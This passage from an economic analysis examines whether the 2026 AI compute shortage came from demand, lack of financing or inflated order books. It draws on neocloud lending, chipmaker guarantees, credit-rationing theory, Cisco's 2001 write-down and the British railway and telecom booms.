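Companies can also borrow in ways that bond totals miss, often through separate vehicles that hyperscalers support with leases and guarantees. The Bank of England puts hyperscalers' combined debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion. If a company moves its borrowing from bonds to such vehicles, the fall in bond issuance looks like a retreat by lenders, although the company is borrowing as much as before.

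Some lenders were probably also less willing to lend. In July Ma reported that Wall Street had become less eager to buy AI debt. In *AI bond deluge tests credit market's appetite* (Baird-Remba, 2026), credit strategists said the bonds were straining investors' portfolios, partly because companies gave little warning of how much they would issue. Their complaint was mostly about volume. The wider spreads also barely change the break-even rent.

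### Weaker borrowers faced a retreat

Nobody publishes a reliable total for neocloud borrowing, so the evidence comes from individual deals. Earlier in 2026 lenders were competing to fund chips. One called the demand for a CoreWeave loan a "food fight", according to 9fin, a debt-market news service. By late October yields on some AI infrastructure bonds and loans had reached double digits, and banks were finding it harder to pass the risk on to insurers and other investors, according to the Chinese site JRJ's *AI债务融资激增 华尔街信贷市场开始担忧吃不消* (2026).

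The clearest case is Nscale, a British neocloud with contracts to supply Anthropic. Its September filing showed that it had no binding financing commitments for the infrastructure it needed to fulfil those contracts. In late October Nvidia was considering billions of dollars of credit support for one of Nscale's data centres, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Considers Billions in Credit Backing for Nscale’s Anthropic Center* (2026). Nscale had a customer but lacked the money, as a company would in a financing-led shortage. However, it may only have been early in its negotiations, since companies often sign customers before lenders.

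In late October, Bank of America's analysts still considered capital ample for investment-grade companies and for projects with a supplier's guarantee. This split resembles Khwaja and Mian's finding that large companies in Pakistan replaced lost loans and small ones could not. But the shock in Pakistan began with the banks, whereas neoclouds may also have become riskier borrowers.

Reuters also reported on 9 November that some banks that had competed for AI deals a few weeks earlier were now reluctant to finance more, even with guarantees from companies such as Google and Anthropic. Two unnamed sources dated the change to the previous few days, after a fall in technology shares and the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections. Reuters didn't report how many banks were involved or whether any had turned down a guaranteed loan. The article is therefore strong evidence that some banks had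 become more reluctant to lend, but weaker evidence that they were lending less.

### What the guarantees cover

Guarantees make spreads harder to interpret, because the spread on a loan guaranteed by a chipmaker may reflect the chipmaker's credit. Spreads on completed loans could stay flat while lenders retreat from every borrower without a guarantee. Growth in guarantees is therefore a sign of lenders' caution, although chipmakers also offer them to win sales.

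Nvidia's commitments have grown quickly. Data Gravity lists a $6.3 billion guarantee for CoreWeave's unsold capacity until 2032 and preliminary agreements in August with six investment firms. Those firms aim to finance $500 billion of AI infrastructure, of which Nvidia may choose to guarantee $125 billion. Nvidia's $105 billion guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio campus covers the data centres, power and transmission but excludes Nvidia's own chips, so lenders can't rely on it to support the value of used GPUs.

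Nvidia has also become choosier. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, told analysts in November that the company was looking hard at which types of companies it wanted to help. According to Technopolis News, she had cut the Ohio guarantee from $250 billion while she was finance chief. Fewer or smaller guarantees would tighten credit for neoclouds even if banks kept the same lending rules.

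Some guarantees do not cover construction. Google's support for the Texas data centre begins only when the building is finished, so bond investors bear the risk of delays and cost overruns until then. The banks therefore expected the bonds to have a speculative rating despite Google's support.

Other guarantees are not yet final. According to Dina (2026), in *Nvidia-backed Zankore raises a $3.1bn loan to buy Nvidia GPUs for Indonesia*, Zankore borrowed $3.1 billion from a group including Citigroup, ING and Natixis, and planned 1 gigawatt of capacity within three years. Nvidia had agreed to buy up to 100 megawatts of unsold capacity for six years. The banks wanted to sell parts of the loan to other lenders by the end of October but had not managed to by early December.

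Faisal (2026), in *Banks Balk at $3.1 Billion Nvidia-Backed AI Chip Loan as Syndication Stalls*, sees the stalled loan as the clearest sign yet that Nvidia's name no longer guarantees funding. That may be true, but the deal had other problems. Nvidia and Zankore had not settled the terms of the guarantee (Hindustan Times, *$3.1 billion AI chip loan backed by Nvidia stalls amid scrutiny*, 2026), and Zankore had not signed the final financial model. The banks also needed an American export licence before they could continue. Any of these problems could have delayed the sale even if lenders were willing, so the case is weak evidence that lenders are retreating.

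### Full loan books or lost confidence

A lender can stop lending because it already has as many AI loans as its rules allow, or because it doubts that borrowers will repay. Both look like a retreat in the sign test. The first problem is easier to fix, because banks can sell loans or lenders with more room can lend instead, while doubts about repayment last until the news improves.

| Evidence | Full loan books | Lost confidence |
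|---|---|---|
| Price of existing loans that banks sell | Close to face value | Well below face value |
| Lenders with few AI loans | Step in at a slightly higher spread | Stay away as well |
| Banks that sell or insure AI loans | Use the room to make new ones | Stop making new ones |
| Early in the new year | Some lending resumes | Little changes |

Much of the evidence up to October is consistent with lenders' loan books being full. Crédit Agricole had reached its limit by July, and a large European bank was approaching its limit for the technology sector in late October. At JPMorgan, the property category that includes data centres had grown from 8% to 12% of commercial real estate loans in three years, to $29 billion. Chris Poggi, a finance lawyer at Ropes & Gray, told Reuters that "debt investors' books have become full".

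Banks have also tried to make room for more lending. By August several had spent months looking for buyers for more than $50 billion of construction debt on data centres that Oracle rents, according to Wallstreetcn. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan, Citi Seek Investors for AI Loan Credit-Risk Transfers* (2026) reports that in November the two banks were seeking investors for synthetic risk transfers. In such a deal the bank keeps the loans and pays investors to bear part of any losses. If this cuts the capital a bank must hold against $1 billion of loans from $100 million to $30 million, the freed $70 million can support another $700 million of loans at the original requirement. The stated aim was to make more AI loans, though banks also adjust their balance sheets before every year-end.

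Prices also suggest that lenders have doubts. HSBC sold a $300 million position in the financing of an Oracle data centre for about 85 cents on the dollar. If the loan paid 7% interest and had five years to run, the buyer would earn about 11% a year. A bank that only needed room to lend would normally not accept that loss, unless potential buyers had no room either. But this was a single sale, of debt linked to a company that many lenders already had too much exposure to.

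In October the cost of insuring the debt of Oracle, Broadcom and SpaceX against default also rose to levels more typical of junk-rated borrowers, according to JRJ. Buyers may have lost confidence in these companies, but banks that have reached their lending limits also buy such insurance so that they can keep lending. The price alone isn't enough to tell which motive was stronger.

The speed of the change in November is stronger evidence of a retreat by lenders, because heavy borrowing doesn't fill loan books in a few days. Some of the new worries concerned politics rather than demand for AI. ING and Société Générale were trying to sell up to $800 million of data-centre debt, partly for fear of tighter regulation after the midterms, according to Sing Tao Daily's *銀行甩賣AI數據中心債務* (2026). Techkoll's *Banker säljer skulder kopplade till datacenter och AI-chip* (2026), which summarises a Financial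 Times report, also mentions public opposition threatening to stop large projects. A lender may expect strong demand for compute and still worry that a local moratorium will leave it with a half-finished building.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, supports parts of both explanations. It describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and reports repeated swings in expectations of AI companies' earnings, which fits shaky confidence. It also says AI investment may be pushing up interest rates worldwide by increasing the demand for capital, which is the heavy-borrowing explanation on a larger scale. Spillovers to other markets had so far been limited.

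January 2027 should be a useful test, because Poggi spoke of investors reaching the most they would lend "this year", and annual budgets of that kind reset. If neoclouds without guarantees can borrow again in the first quarter at spreads close to those of mid-2026, the main problem was probably that lenders had reached their limits. A limit on a bank's total exposure doesn't reset each year, though, so a bank like Crédit Agricole would still have to sell loans or wait for repayments.

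## Reading waitlists, sold-out notices and inflated orders

The sign test works only when prices move. Many compute providers instead keep their listed prices and turn customers away, and many lenders keep their interest rates and turn borrowers away. Economists call it rationing when sellers or lenders allocate by queue, quota or relationship because the price does not clear the market. Forecasters then have to rely on waitlists, "sold out" notices and order books. These are good evidence that some demand went unmet, but they measure its size poorly because buyers in a queue often ask for far more than they need.

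### Why providers keep a waitlist instead of raising the rent

A provider with a long waitlist could raise its rental prices until the list disappeared. Carlton (1991), in *The Theory of Allocation and Its Implications for Marketing and Industrial Structure*, explains why sellers often don't. Demand is uncertain and prices take time and effort to change, so sellers need another way to decide who gets the goods. A seller that knows its customers may allocate goods better than prices would, such as by favouring customers who will still buy when demand is weak.

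A provider may also ration capacity because a startup has to spend money adapting its software to the provider's machines and storage before it can use them, and can't get that money back. Gilbert and Klemperer's *An Equilibrium Theory of Rationing* (2000) shows that a seller whose customers face such costs may earn more by committing to a price that leaves some of them unserved than by charging the market-clearing price.

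Suppose a startup wants 100,000 GPU-hours a month and can afford at most $3 an hour. Chips are plentiful in half the months and scarce in the rest. If the provider charges $2.50 in plentiful months and $4 in scarce ones, the startup gains $50,000 in each plentiful month and nothing in scarce ones, or $300,000 a year. If the provider charges $2.50 all year and fills half of each request in scarce months, the startup gains $450,000. A startup that must spend $360,000 to move its software will therefore come only if the price is fixed. In scarce months, the provider gives up $1.50 an hour from customers who would have paid $4, so the fixed price is more profitable only if it attracts enough customers who would otherwise stay away.

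This fits on-demand rentals better than spot rentals, whose users expect to lose their machines and can move more easily. In spring 2026 the same shortage led providers to ration on-demand chips and, according to SemiAnalysis, had customers competing to pay $14 an hour for B200s on Amazon's spot market.

A sold-out notice also doesn't show how far demand exceeds supply. A provider with 1,000 chips is sold out whether customers want 1,001 or 5,000. *Inducing Herding with Capacity Constraints* (Parakhonyak and Vikander, 2016) shows that a seller can profit from this. Buyers who see a sell-out know only that demand exceeded capacity, so they allow for the possibility that it was very high and may conclude that the product is better than they thought. Providers were rushing to add chips in 2026, so they were probably not limiting capacity on purpose. But investors who hear that a cloud company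 is "sold out" can make the same inference as the buyers in the model.

### Why lenders turn borrowers away

*Credit Rationing in Markets with Imperfect Information* (Stiglitz and Weiss, 1981) gives the classic explanation for rationed loans. A lender cannot fully tell safe borrowers from risky ones. If it raises its interest rate, the safe borrowers leave first, because they expect to pay the higher rate in full. Those who remain are more likely to default. Higher rates also encourage borrowers to take on riskier projects, since the lender bears part of the loss if the projects fail. Beyond some point, a higher rate therefore earns the lender less.

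Suppose half the neoclouds applying for loans repay 99% of the time but will not borrow above 12% interest. The other half repay 87% of the time and will borrow at up to 18%. A borrower that defaults repays nothing.

| Interest rate | Who applies | Lender's expected return |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | Both groups | 4.2% |
| 13% | Risky only | −1.7% |
| 18% | Risky only | 2.7% |

The lender does best at 12%, however long the queue. An applicant who offers 15% only makes the lender suspicious.

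Stiglitz and Weiss prove that, as long as lenders are rationing credit, a change in the supply of funds changes how much loan demand goes unmet but not the interest rate. If neoclouds want to borrow $10 billion at 12% and lenders have $8 billion, $2 billion of demand goes unmet. If lenders cut their funds to $5 billion, unmet demand rises to $5 billion and the rate is still 12%. A forecaster waiting for wider credit spreads would therefore miss the retreat of capital.

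Their definition of rationing also covers whole groups that cannot borrow at any rate but could if lenders had more funds. Neoclouds without a hyperscaler's contract were in a similar position in mid-2026. This doesn't prove that the same mechanism was at work, because insurers' capital rules and banks' limits on AI lending would shut out the same companies. Either way, spreads on the loans that close are a poor guide to how many borrowers lenders refused.

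Unmet demand for loans can lengthen the waitlist for compute. Suppose customers are waiting for 5,000 GPUs that a neocloud could buy for $50,000 each. At an 80% advance rate, it needs to borrow $200 million. If lenders offer only $120 million, it can buy 3,000 GPUs, and customers for the other 2,000 keep waiting. Rents and interest rates may both stay the same. *Methods of Estimation for Multi-Market Disequilibrium Models* (Ito, 1980) develops a way to estimate two markets together when unmet demand in one affects the other. Applying it to AI compute would require records of both refused loans and unserved customers, which nobody outside the industry has.

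### The short side of the market

When the price does not clear the market, the amount traded is the lesser of what buyers want and what sellers offer. Economists call this the short-side rule, because whichever side wants to trade less decides the quantity. With D for demand and S for supply,

- **quantity traded:** Q = min(D, S)

If providers have 100,000 GPUs, the data show 100,000 whether users want 101,000 or 130,000 at the listed rent.

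Jaffee and Fair (1972), in *Methods of Estimation for Markets in Disequilibrium*, proposed four ways to estimate supply and demand under this rule, and tried them on the American housing and mortgage market. One lets the data decide which periods had excess demand without assuming anything about prices. The others use the change in the price as a clue. Two of them use only its direction, so that a rising price indicates excess demand and a falling one excess supply. The last also uses its size:

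- **price change:** ΔP = γ × (D − S)

Here γ is the speed at which the price responds to a gap between demand and supply. When the price rises, the quantity traded, Q, equals supply, and demand is Q + ΔP / γ, where ΔP is the price change. If rents rise by 10 cents a month for every 10,000 GPUs of unmet demand, and all 100,000 GPUs are in use, a 30-cent rise in one month implies that users wanted 130,000.

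Two years later, a further study with the same title (Kelejian and Fair, 1974) corrected one of the methods that use the direction of the price. The original method's estimates would not have settled on the right answer even with unlimited data. Free software such as the R package *markets* now does the calculations, but there are far too few observations of the compute market to estimate a full model.

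The last method is still useful for comparing months, because γ cancels out. The table applies it to the H100 price history that SemiAnalysis publishes.

| Month | Posted on-demand rent | One-year contract, midpoint | Change in cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.700 | |
| November | $2.20–3.00 | $1.725 | +2.5 |
| December | $2.20–3.00 | $1.725 | 0 |
| January 2026 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.775 | +5 |
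| February | Sold out | $2.075 | +30 |
| March | Sold out | $2.350 | +27.5 |
| April | Sold out | $2.400 | +5 |

The on-demand rental price stayed in the same range for four months, until there was nothing left to rent. The price of a one-year contract rose only slightly in January, although most of the remaining spare capacity disappeared in January and February. By Jaffee and Fair's formula, unmet demand for one-year contracts was about six times as large in February as in April, but the entry for both months is "sold out".

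The factor of six is rough because it uses the midpoints of wide ranges and assumes that negotiated rents always respond to shortages at the same speed. But April's small rise suggests that the contract market was close to clearing at about $2.40, while customers who wanted a machine for a day still couldn't get one.

The short-side rule also explains why SemiAnalysis recommends watching utilisation rather than price in the on-demand market. If providers have rented out 60% of their chips, the quantity in use equals demand, so a rise to 80% means demand has grown by a third. At 100%, the quantity in use equals supply and stops rising with demand. A forecaster then needs a measure that still changes with demand, such as contract rents or customer waiting times.

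### How queues come to overstate demand

A buyer who urgently needs 1,000 GPUs may ask three sellers for 1,000 each, so together the sellers see demand for 3,000. When one delivers, the buyer cancels the other two requests. Apparent demand falls by 2,000 GPUs in a day, though the buyer wants as much compute as before.

Suppose ten such buyers face sellers with only 6,000 GPUs in total. The buyers' orders add up to 30,000, so the shortage looks like 24,000 GPUs when it is really 4,000. If sellers add 4,000, every buyer is satisfied and the queue disappears. If they instead add enough to fill all the orders, they will own three times as many GPUs as the buyers wanted.

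Buyers can also inflate their orders with a single seller. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, analysed a manufacturer that shares out scarce goods in proportion to orders. If ten buyers each order the 100 units they need and the manufacturer has 500, each gets 50. A buyer who orders 200 while the rest order 100 gets 91. But if all ten order 200, each gets 50 again, and the manufacturer now believes that demand is 2,000 units instead of 1,000. Lee and colleagues proved that it is rational for every buyer here to order more than it needs, and warned that such orders may have little or even negative value as information.

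*An Equilibrium Analysis of Linear, Proportional and Uniform Allocation of Scarce Capacity* (Lariviere and Cachon, 1999) found that when a supplier shares scarce capacity in proportion to orders, there may be no stable set of orders, in which case a buyer can justify an order of any size. Under uniform allocation, which gives buyers roughly equal shares but never more than they asked for, buyers order what they need. *Capacity Choice and Allocation* (1999), by the same pair, showed that inflated orders can lead a supplier to build more capacity than it would if buyers were truthful, and that even this larger capacity will look much too small against the order book. A chip supplier can therefore expand and still report that demand far exceeds supply.

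*The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains*, a companion article by Lee and colleagues, describes how buyers who feared a shortage of memory chips in the 1980s ordered from several suppliers, bought from the first that could deliver and cancelled the rest. When Hewlett-Packard rationed its LaserJet III printer, orders surged, and its managers couldn't tell which were real. Many resellers cancelled orders once the company lifted the limits, and the excess stock and unnecessary capacity cost it millions of dollars.

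Honest buyers can exaggerate too. A company that sees its sales jump raises its forecast, and then orders enough to cover the higher forecast until the goods arrive. The longer the wait, the bigger the order. In the model used by Lee and colleagues, the variance of orders divided by the variance of sales is

- 1 + 2ρ(1 − ρ^(L+1))(1 − ρ^(L+2)) / (1 − ρ)

where L is the delivery time in months and ρ is the share of a surprise in sales that lasts into the next month. If ρ is 0.8, orders vary about four times as much as sales with a three-month wait and about eight times as much with a twelve-month wait. The model describes retailers restocking shelves, so these numbers do not carry over directly to neoclouds buying chips, but the effect of a long wait should.

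Bray, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect*, studied 73 stores of a Chinese supermarket chain over 1,370 days. The stores could see how much stock their shared distribution centre held. They placed an order on 12.8% of days when that stock was in its lowest tenth, compared with 9.6% of other days. These rushes to order increased the measured swings in orders by 6% to 19%.

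The distribution centre filled orders in the sequence it received them, so a store that asked for too much got goods it didn't want. This removed the reason to lie, but not the reason to hoard. Bray and colleagues explain that a lying store orders two weeks' supply in the hope of receiving one, while a hoarding store wants two weeks' supply because it expects bare shelves. Compute buyers can do either. False orders disappear when a seller delivers, but hoarded chips produce real contracts and revenue, and the correction comes later, when the hoarder stops renting or sublets.

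### Cisco in 2001

Cisco, which makes equipment that directs internet traffic, wrote down $2.25 billion of excess inventory in the spring of 2001, as the telecom boom collapsed. For most of the previous year, its customers had faced long waits. According to MHL News, a logistics trade publication, customers and resellers began placing duplicate orders with several distributors. Cisco stockpiled components and helped its contract manufacturers buy more parts. Then customers cancelled the duplicates, new orders did not arrive, and the backlog disappeared.

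In April 2001 Cisco warned investors that revenue would fall by about 30% in one quarter, from $6.7 billion. Its finance chief, Larry Carter, said that demand had exceeded expectations for most of 2000 and that the company had kept adding inventory and capacity. Quarterly sales turned out to be $4.73 billion, only 4% less than a year earlier. Cisco lost so much because it had bought parts for a year of rapid growth. According to its 2001 annual report, earlier shortages had led it to stockpile components with long lead times and commit to buying more. By late July it had used only $49 million of the inventory it had written down and scrapped another $105 million. It had also paid roughly $200 million to settle purchase commitments for which it had set aside $329 million.

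The write-down prompted *The Impact of Duplicate Orders on Demand Estimation and Capacity Investment* (Armony and Plambeck, 2005), which models a manufacturer that sells through two distributors. When both are out of stock, a customer orders from both and cancels one order when the other arrives. A manufacturer that doesn't know this overestimates demand, because it counts some customers twice. It also overestimates customers' impatience, because each cancelled duplicate looks like a sale lost to delay. This makes extra capacity seem more valuable than it is. In one example, the manufacturer ends up with 20% too much capacity. The errors can also lead to too little capacity in the short term.

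Armony and Plambeck conclude that the economic downturn was not the only cause of Cisco's loss. Their model makes this plausible, but it does not measure how many of Cisco's orders were duplicates, and real demand was certainly falling. The Los Angeles Times (2001) reported that internet startups had been failing for nearly a year, that the telephone companies Sprint and WorldCom had cut their spending in December, and that failed startups were selling barely used Cisco equipment on eBay at steep discounts. Some orders disappeared because they had never been real and others because the buyers had run out of money, and Cisco could not tell the two apart from its order book.

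### What "sold out" meant in spring 2026

The AI rental market in early 2026 showed many of the behaviours in these models. On-demand capacity was sold out for every type of GPU, and renters refused to release machines even after providers raised prices. SemiAnalysis asked providers for just 64 H100s or H200s, and half had none available. Some large neoclouds stopped renting out single servers, and some renters sublet parts of their clusters.

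Holding on to an idle machine was often sensible. Eight H100s at $2.60 an hour each cost about $7,000 for two weeks. Suppose a team that releases them has a 50% chance of not getting them back, and the resulting delay would cost it $20,000. The expected loss from releasing them is $10,000, so the team keeps paying. If the shortage eases and the risk drops to 10%, the expected loss falls to $2,000 and the team releases them. Many renters will reach this point at about the same time, so hoarded capacity can return to the market suddenly, even if nobody's need for compute has changed.

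Carmakers often allocate scarce models according to dealers' past sales. Lariviere and Cachon showed that this gives dealers a reason to sell more in quiet periods than they otherwise would, to protect their future allocation. Large renters that want priority for the next generation of chips may have the same reason to keep renting the old ones.

Renewals are stronger evidence of real demand than sold-out notices or waitlists because they commit the customer to pay. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the same rate they had agreed to two or three years earlier. One-year contracts cost $2.65 to $3.30 in the second half of 2023, so a customer renewing at the middle of that range in March 2026 paid about a quarter more than the going rate, presumably because moving would have been costly or because it could find nothing else.

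Most of these reports are anecdotes from a firm that helps customers find GPUs. But they are consistent with the rise in contract rents, and a broker would have little reason to invent renters who refused to give up their machines. The reports are good evidence that demand exceeded supply at the prevailing prices, but much weaker evidence about whether a lack of chips, power or loans limited supply.

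SemiAnalysis also described neoclouds rushing to secure servers before prices rose further, which pushed prices up again. This rush makes servers scarcer today, but once those servers are running they add to the supply of GPU-hours, unlike a startup's idle cluster.

### Checking a queue

| Check | Points to firm demand | Points to an inflated queue |
|---|---|---|
| Deposits | Large and non-refundable | None, or refundable |
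| Cancellation rights | Order binds months before delivery | Buyer can cancel until delivery |
| Delivery dates | Buyers wait as long as sellers said | Chips arrive well ahead of the quoted date |
| Duplicate requests | Each buyer is with one seller | Same names on several sellers' lists |
| Resale | Sublet rents at or above the original rent | Sublet rents below it |

Deposits are the most useful check because they make duplicate orders expensive. A 25% prepayment on a one-year H100 contract at $2.35 an hour is about $5,100 per chip. A buyer that signed with three sellers to fill one order would risk more than $10,000 per chip on capacity it did not want, whereas joining three waitlists costs nothing. A forecaster should therefore count prepaid contracts at close to full value and give waitlists very little weight.

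Readers can similarly discount order totals by checking the cancellation terms. Lee and colleagues describe a common type of contract in which a buyer sends a forecast 18 weeks before delivery, may change it by up to 30% after four weeks and by up to 15% four weeks later, and is then bound by it. The buyer can cut an initial forecast of 1,000 units to 700 and then to 595, so only 595 are firm at the start.

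Comparing quoted waits with actual delivery dates can show how inflated a queue is. In the example with 30,000 requests for 10,000 GPUs, sellers who together deliver 2,000 a month would quote a wait of up to 15 months. But buyers leave the other two lists once they are served, so all of them have their chips after five months. The quoted wait divided by the actual wait gives the inflation factor, which here is three. If buyers who faced the 12-to-15-month wait that Baseten described in June 2026 receive their chips well before the summer of 2027, either production sped up or the queue was inflated. Nvidia's shipment figures should help distinguish between the two.

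Outsiders rarely see duplicate requests directly. Plambeck told MHL News that Intel and other chipmakers ignored booking data because they could not separate duplicates from true demand. Brokers are better placed to spot duplicates, since the same customer may approach several of their suppliers. A forecaster can also ask providers why customers leave a waitlist and how many had found chips elsewhere.

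The number of sublet listings could rise either in a shortage or when renters have more compute than they need, so the price is needed to tell which. A renter who pays $2.35 and sublets at $3 is profiting from a shortage. One who sublets at $1.80 is limiting its loss on compute it doesn't need, like the failed startups that sold their Cisco equipment on eBay.

The reason for a cancellation matters as much as the number of cancellations. If a buyer cancels because another seller has delivered, the chips it needed are in use and the capacity forecast should stay the same. If it cancels because its loan fell through, the chips have not arrived, and capacity will fall short of plans unless someone else takes over the order. Both cancellations look the same to the seller, and the way to tell them apart is to check whether the buyer has received chips from anyone.

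## What price, orders and credit showed in earlier infrastructure booms

Rents, credit spreads and order books can each mislead a forecaster who looks at only one of them. Because earlier booms are over, the sequence in which these indicators changed is on record. In the British railway boom of the 1840s and the American telecom boom of the late 1990s, people saw fast growth and assumed demand would keep up with construction. In American shale oil in 2021 and 2022, and in dry-bulk shipping, investors' willingness to pay for new capacity had more influence on supply.

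### British railways: real growth, far too many orders

Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway in 1843, when good harvests, low interest rates and rising dividends revived interest in building more. Campbell (2012), in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania*, followed the market week by week using newspaper share tables. Shares in established railways rose 72% between January 1843 and 8 August 1845, while other large companies' shares rose 16%. Railway shares then fell 18% by the end of November, held steady through 1846 and declined until 1850. They ended that year 27% below their starting point.

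Anyone who looked at railway traffic and revenue during the boom in 1845 would rightly have found strong demand. Receipts on the ten largest railways rose by about 41% between 1843 and 1846, on only 25% more track. Fares had come down, and third-class traffic almost tripled.

Orders grew much faster. Each new line needed Parliament's approval, and the mileage approved rose from 91 in 1843 to 805 in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846, according to Odlyzko's *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010). It fell to 1,354 in 1847 and to 8 in 1850.

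The nearest railway equivalent to a GPU's hourly rent is annual revenue per mile of track, since nobody rented out track by the hour. *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012) gives the mileage and the revenue per mile, and multiplying them gives the industry's total revenue.

| Year | Miles in service | Revenue per mile | Total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1844 | 2,240 | £3,280 | £7.3 million |
| 1845 | 2,536 | £3,470 | £8.8 million |
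| 1846 | 3,142 | £3,300 | £10.4 million |
| 1847 | 3,945 | £2,870 | £11.3 million |
| 1848 | 5,127 | £2,560 | £13.1 million |
| 1849 | 5,996 | £2,100 | £12.6 million |
| 1850 | 6,621 | £2,080 | £13.8 million |

Total revenue grew by more than half between 1845 and 1850, while revenue per mile fell by 40%. The 5% fall in revenue per mile in 1846 would have been easy to dismiss, but by early 1848 a forecaster with these figures would have seen a second consecutive fall, of 13%. That was more than a year before share prices reached their lowest point in October 1849. But construction spending had already peaked in 1847, so the warning came too late for most of the people who paid for the lines.

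Investors could have seen the warning earlier by calculating how much revenue the new lines would need. By mid-1846 Parliament had approved enough track to bring the rail network to about 10,000 miles, and promoters promised investors annual revenue of about £2,000 per mile. For the old lines to keep earning £8.8 million and some 7,500 new miles to earn what their promoters promised, the industry would have needed almost £24 million a year, or 2.7 times its 1845 revenue. Annual revenue had reached £13.8 million by 1850, with only about half of the approved mileage built.

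Economic historians disagree about whether investors should have foreseen this. Odlyzko argues that by mid-1846 they had enough information to know that their hopes were, on average, unrealistic. Campbell is more forgiving, pointing out that most railways had paid dividends for only a few years, and that nobody could easily have predicted the potato blight, the financial crisis of 1847 or how many lines Parliament would allow. Odlyzko seems right about the forecast from mid-1846 onwards, because Parliament's approvals were public by then, but Campbell's explanation better fits the share prices of early 1845.

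Campbell also tested how far ahead investors could see. Railways with a high share price relative to their dividend raised their dividends faster over the next two years, but the relationship then disappeared, and it reversed in the fourth and fifth years. Without allowing for future dividend growth, railway shares look significantly overpriced in 80 of the 417 weeks he studied. That falls to zero after allowing for the growth that actually occurred over the next two years, but rises to 41 weeks when six years of growth are included. Investors therefore forecast dividends well for the period when traffic was outgrowing track, but poorly for the period after the new track opened.

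Amateur investors were not the main problem in the British Railway Mania. In *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, Campbell and Turner (2012) examined investor records and found very few investors they could call naive. Railway insiders also invested substantial amounts of their own capital. An insider's investment shows belief in a project, which is weaker evidence that the project is sound than it seems.

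### How share calls made weak demand look like a shortage of money

Most new railways sold their shares in instalments. Investors paid a small deposit and promised to pay the rest when the company "called" it. By the end of 1845, 186 new railways on the London market had issued shares with a full price of £158.0 million but had collected only £15.6 million, according to Campbell's *Bubbles and Leverage* (2010). That was enough to fully finance fewer than 19 of them.

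Paying for railway shares in instalments magnified investors' gains. An investor who had paid £2 of a £20 share doubled the money if its market price rose to £4, although the £2 gain was only 10% of the share's full cost. In 1845, new railway shares rose by an average of 107% on their first day of trading. Had investors paid in full, the gain would have been about 7% or less.

Most of the calls came between 1846 and 1848, when many companies were building at once. Shareholders who lacked the cash had to sell assets. Campbell studied 971 calls and found that a share fell by an average of 9.7% relative to other railway shares in the week of its call. Over five weeks the average fall was 4.7%, so hurried selling probably caused about half of the first week's fall.

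Railway shares fell mostly because lines were less profitable than promoters had projected. Construction cost about 50% more than projected, running expenses took half of revenue instead of 40%, and revenue was 30–40% lower. At the promised cost of £20,000 a mile and revenue of £2,000 a mile each year, a line would have earned 6% on its cost. With construction costs 50% higher, revenue 35% lower and running expenses at half of revenue, it earned about 2%. Many observers had instead concluded that shares were falling because investors had run out of money, and that prices would recover once companies stopped building. Blaming an AI compute shortage on a lack of financing is the same diagnosis.

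Revenue per mile was the best figure for separating the two explanations, because a call on shareholders for more capital does not change how many people take the train. *'The Greatest Bubble in History'* (Campbell and Turner, 2010) also tested whether share prices fell because railways had spread so widely that their risks became risks to the whole economy, leading investors to demand a higher return. It found little evidence for this.

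Credit tightened when the Bank of England raised its discount rate from 2.5% to 3.5% in October and November 1845, partly to slow the loss of gold that was paying for imported grain. A severe banking panic followed in 1847. Newspapers had worried about money for the new lines since the spring of 1845. Odlyzko points out that critics in the 1830s had asked whether enough people would use the railways, and that by 1845 this question had almost disappeared from public debate. Critics were so concerned with how Britain would pay for the lines that many assumed the lines would be profitable once open.

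Construction hardly responded to the panic. Railway investment was 5.7% of GDP in 1846, 6.7% in 1847 and 4.7% in 1848. Even in 1850, investment was higher than in any year before 1845, because companies that had already spent so much preferred a small return on a finished line to nothing from an abandoned one. Capacity can therefore keep growing for years after investors have changed their minds.

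Dividends were among the last signs to turn, peaking at 7.3% of paid-up capital in July 1847, almost two years after share prices. Accounting practices delayed their fall. A railway with 100 old miles that was building 200 more might have 250 miles in service and count the profits from all of them, but pay dividends on the capital behind only 150, because shares in an unfinished branch did not yet qualify. If each mile cost £20,000 and earned a £1,000 profit, the company could report a return of 8.3% when the true figure was 5%.

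The clearest evidence came at the end, in November 1849, when the *Railway Times* published the findings of an inquiry into one company, the York and North Midland. Lines that Parliament had authorised before the boom were earning 7.0%, those from 1845 were earning 0.6%, and those from 1846 less than 0.1%, a difference that averages had hidden for years.

### Telecoms: a growth rate that held for two years

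In the late 1990s, telecom companies laid fibre-optic cable on the assumption that internet traffic was doubling every three or four months. An often-repeated version of the claim was that it doubled every 100 days, which would mean more than twelvefold growth in a year. Odlyzko later associated that version with the carrier WorldCom and its internet subsidiary UUNet, in a message to network engineers that Lee (2010) reposted in *off-topic*.

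Traffic did grow that fast for a short time in 1995 and 1996, according to Odlyzko's *Internet growth*, written while he was at the telephone company AT&T. From 1997 it roughly doubled every year, as it had in the early 1990s. Odlyzko and his colleague Kerry Coffman published this estimate in October 1998. Two years later James Crowe, the head of the network company Level 3, was still citing the faster rate to financial analysts as proof that the supply of American fibre could not meet demand within the next few years.

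Traffic that doubles every three months grows 256-fold in two years, while traffic that doubles every year grows fourfold. A company that built for the first rate and got the second would have 64 times as much capacity as it needed.

Odlyzko used simple arithmetic to reject the claim that internet traffic was doubling every three months. At that rate, traffic would have grown almost 17 million times from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000. It would then have averaged about 1.5 million bits per second, day and night, for each of 500 million internet users. Most users had modems limited to 28,000 bits per second and were online for less than an hour a day.

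Odlyzko's best data come from SWITCH, the Swiss academic network, which paid for a link to the United States. Between May 1996 and February 2001, traffic on the link grew by 88% a year and its capacity by 165% a year. At those rates, the share of the capacity in use fell by about four-fifths. SWITCH is only one subsidised network, though he describes the pattern as general.

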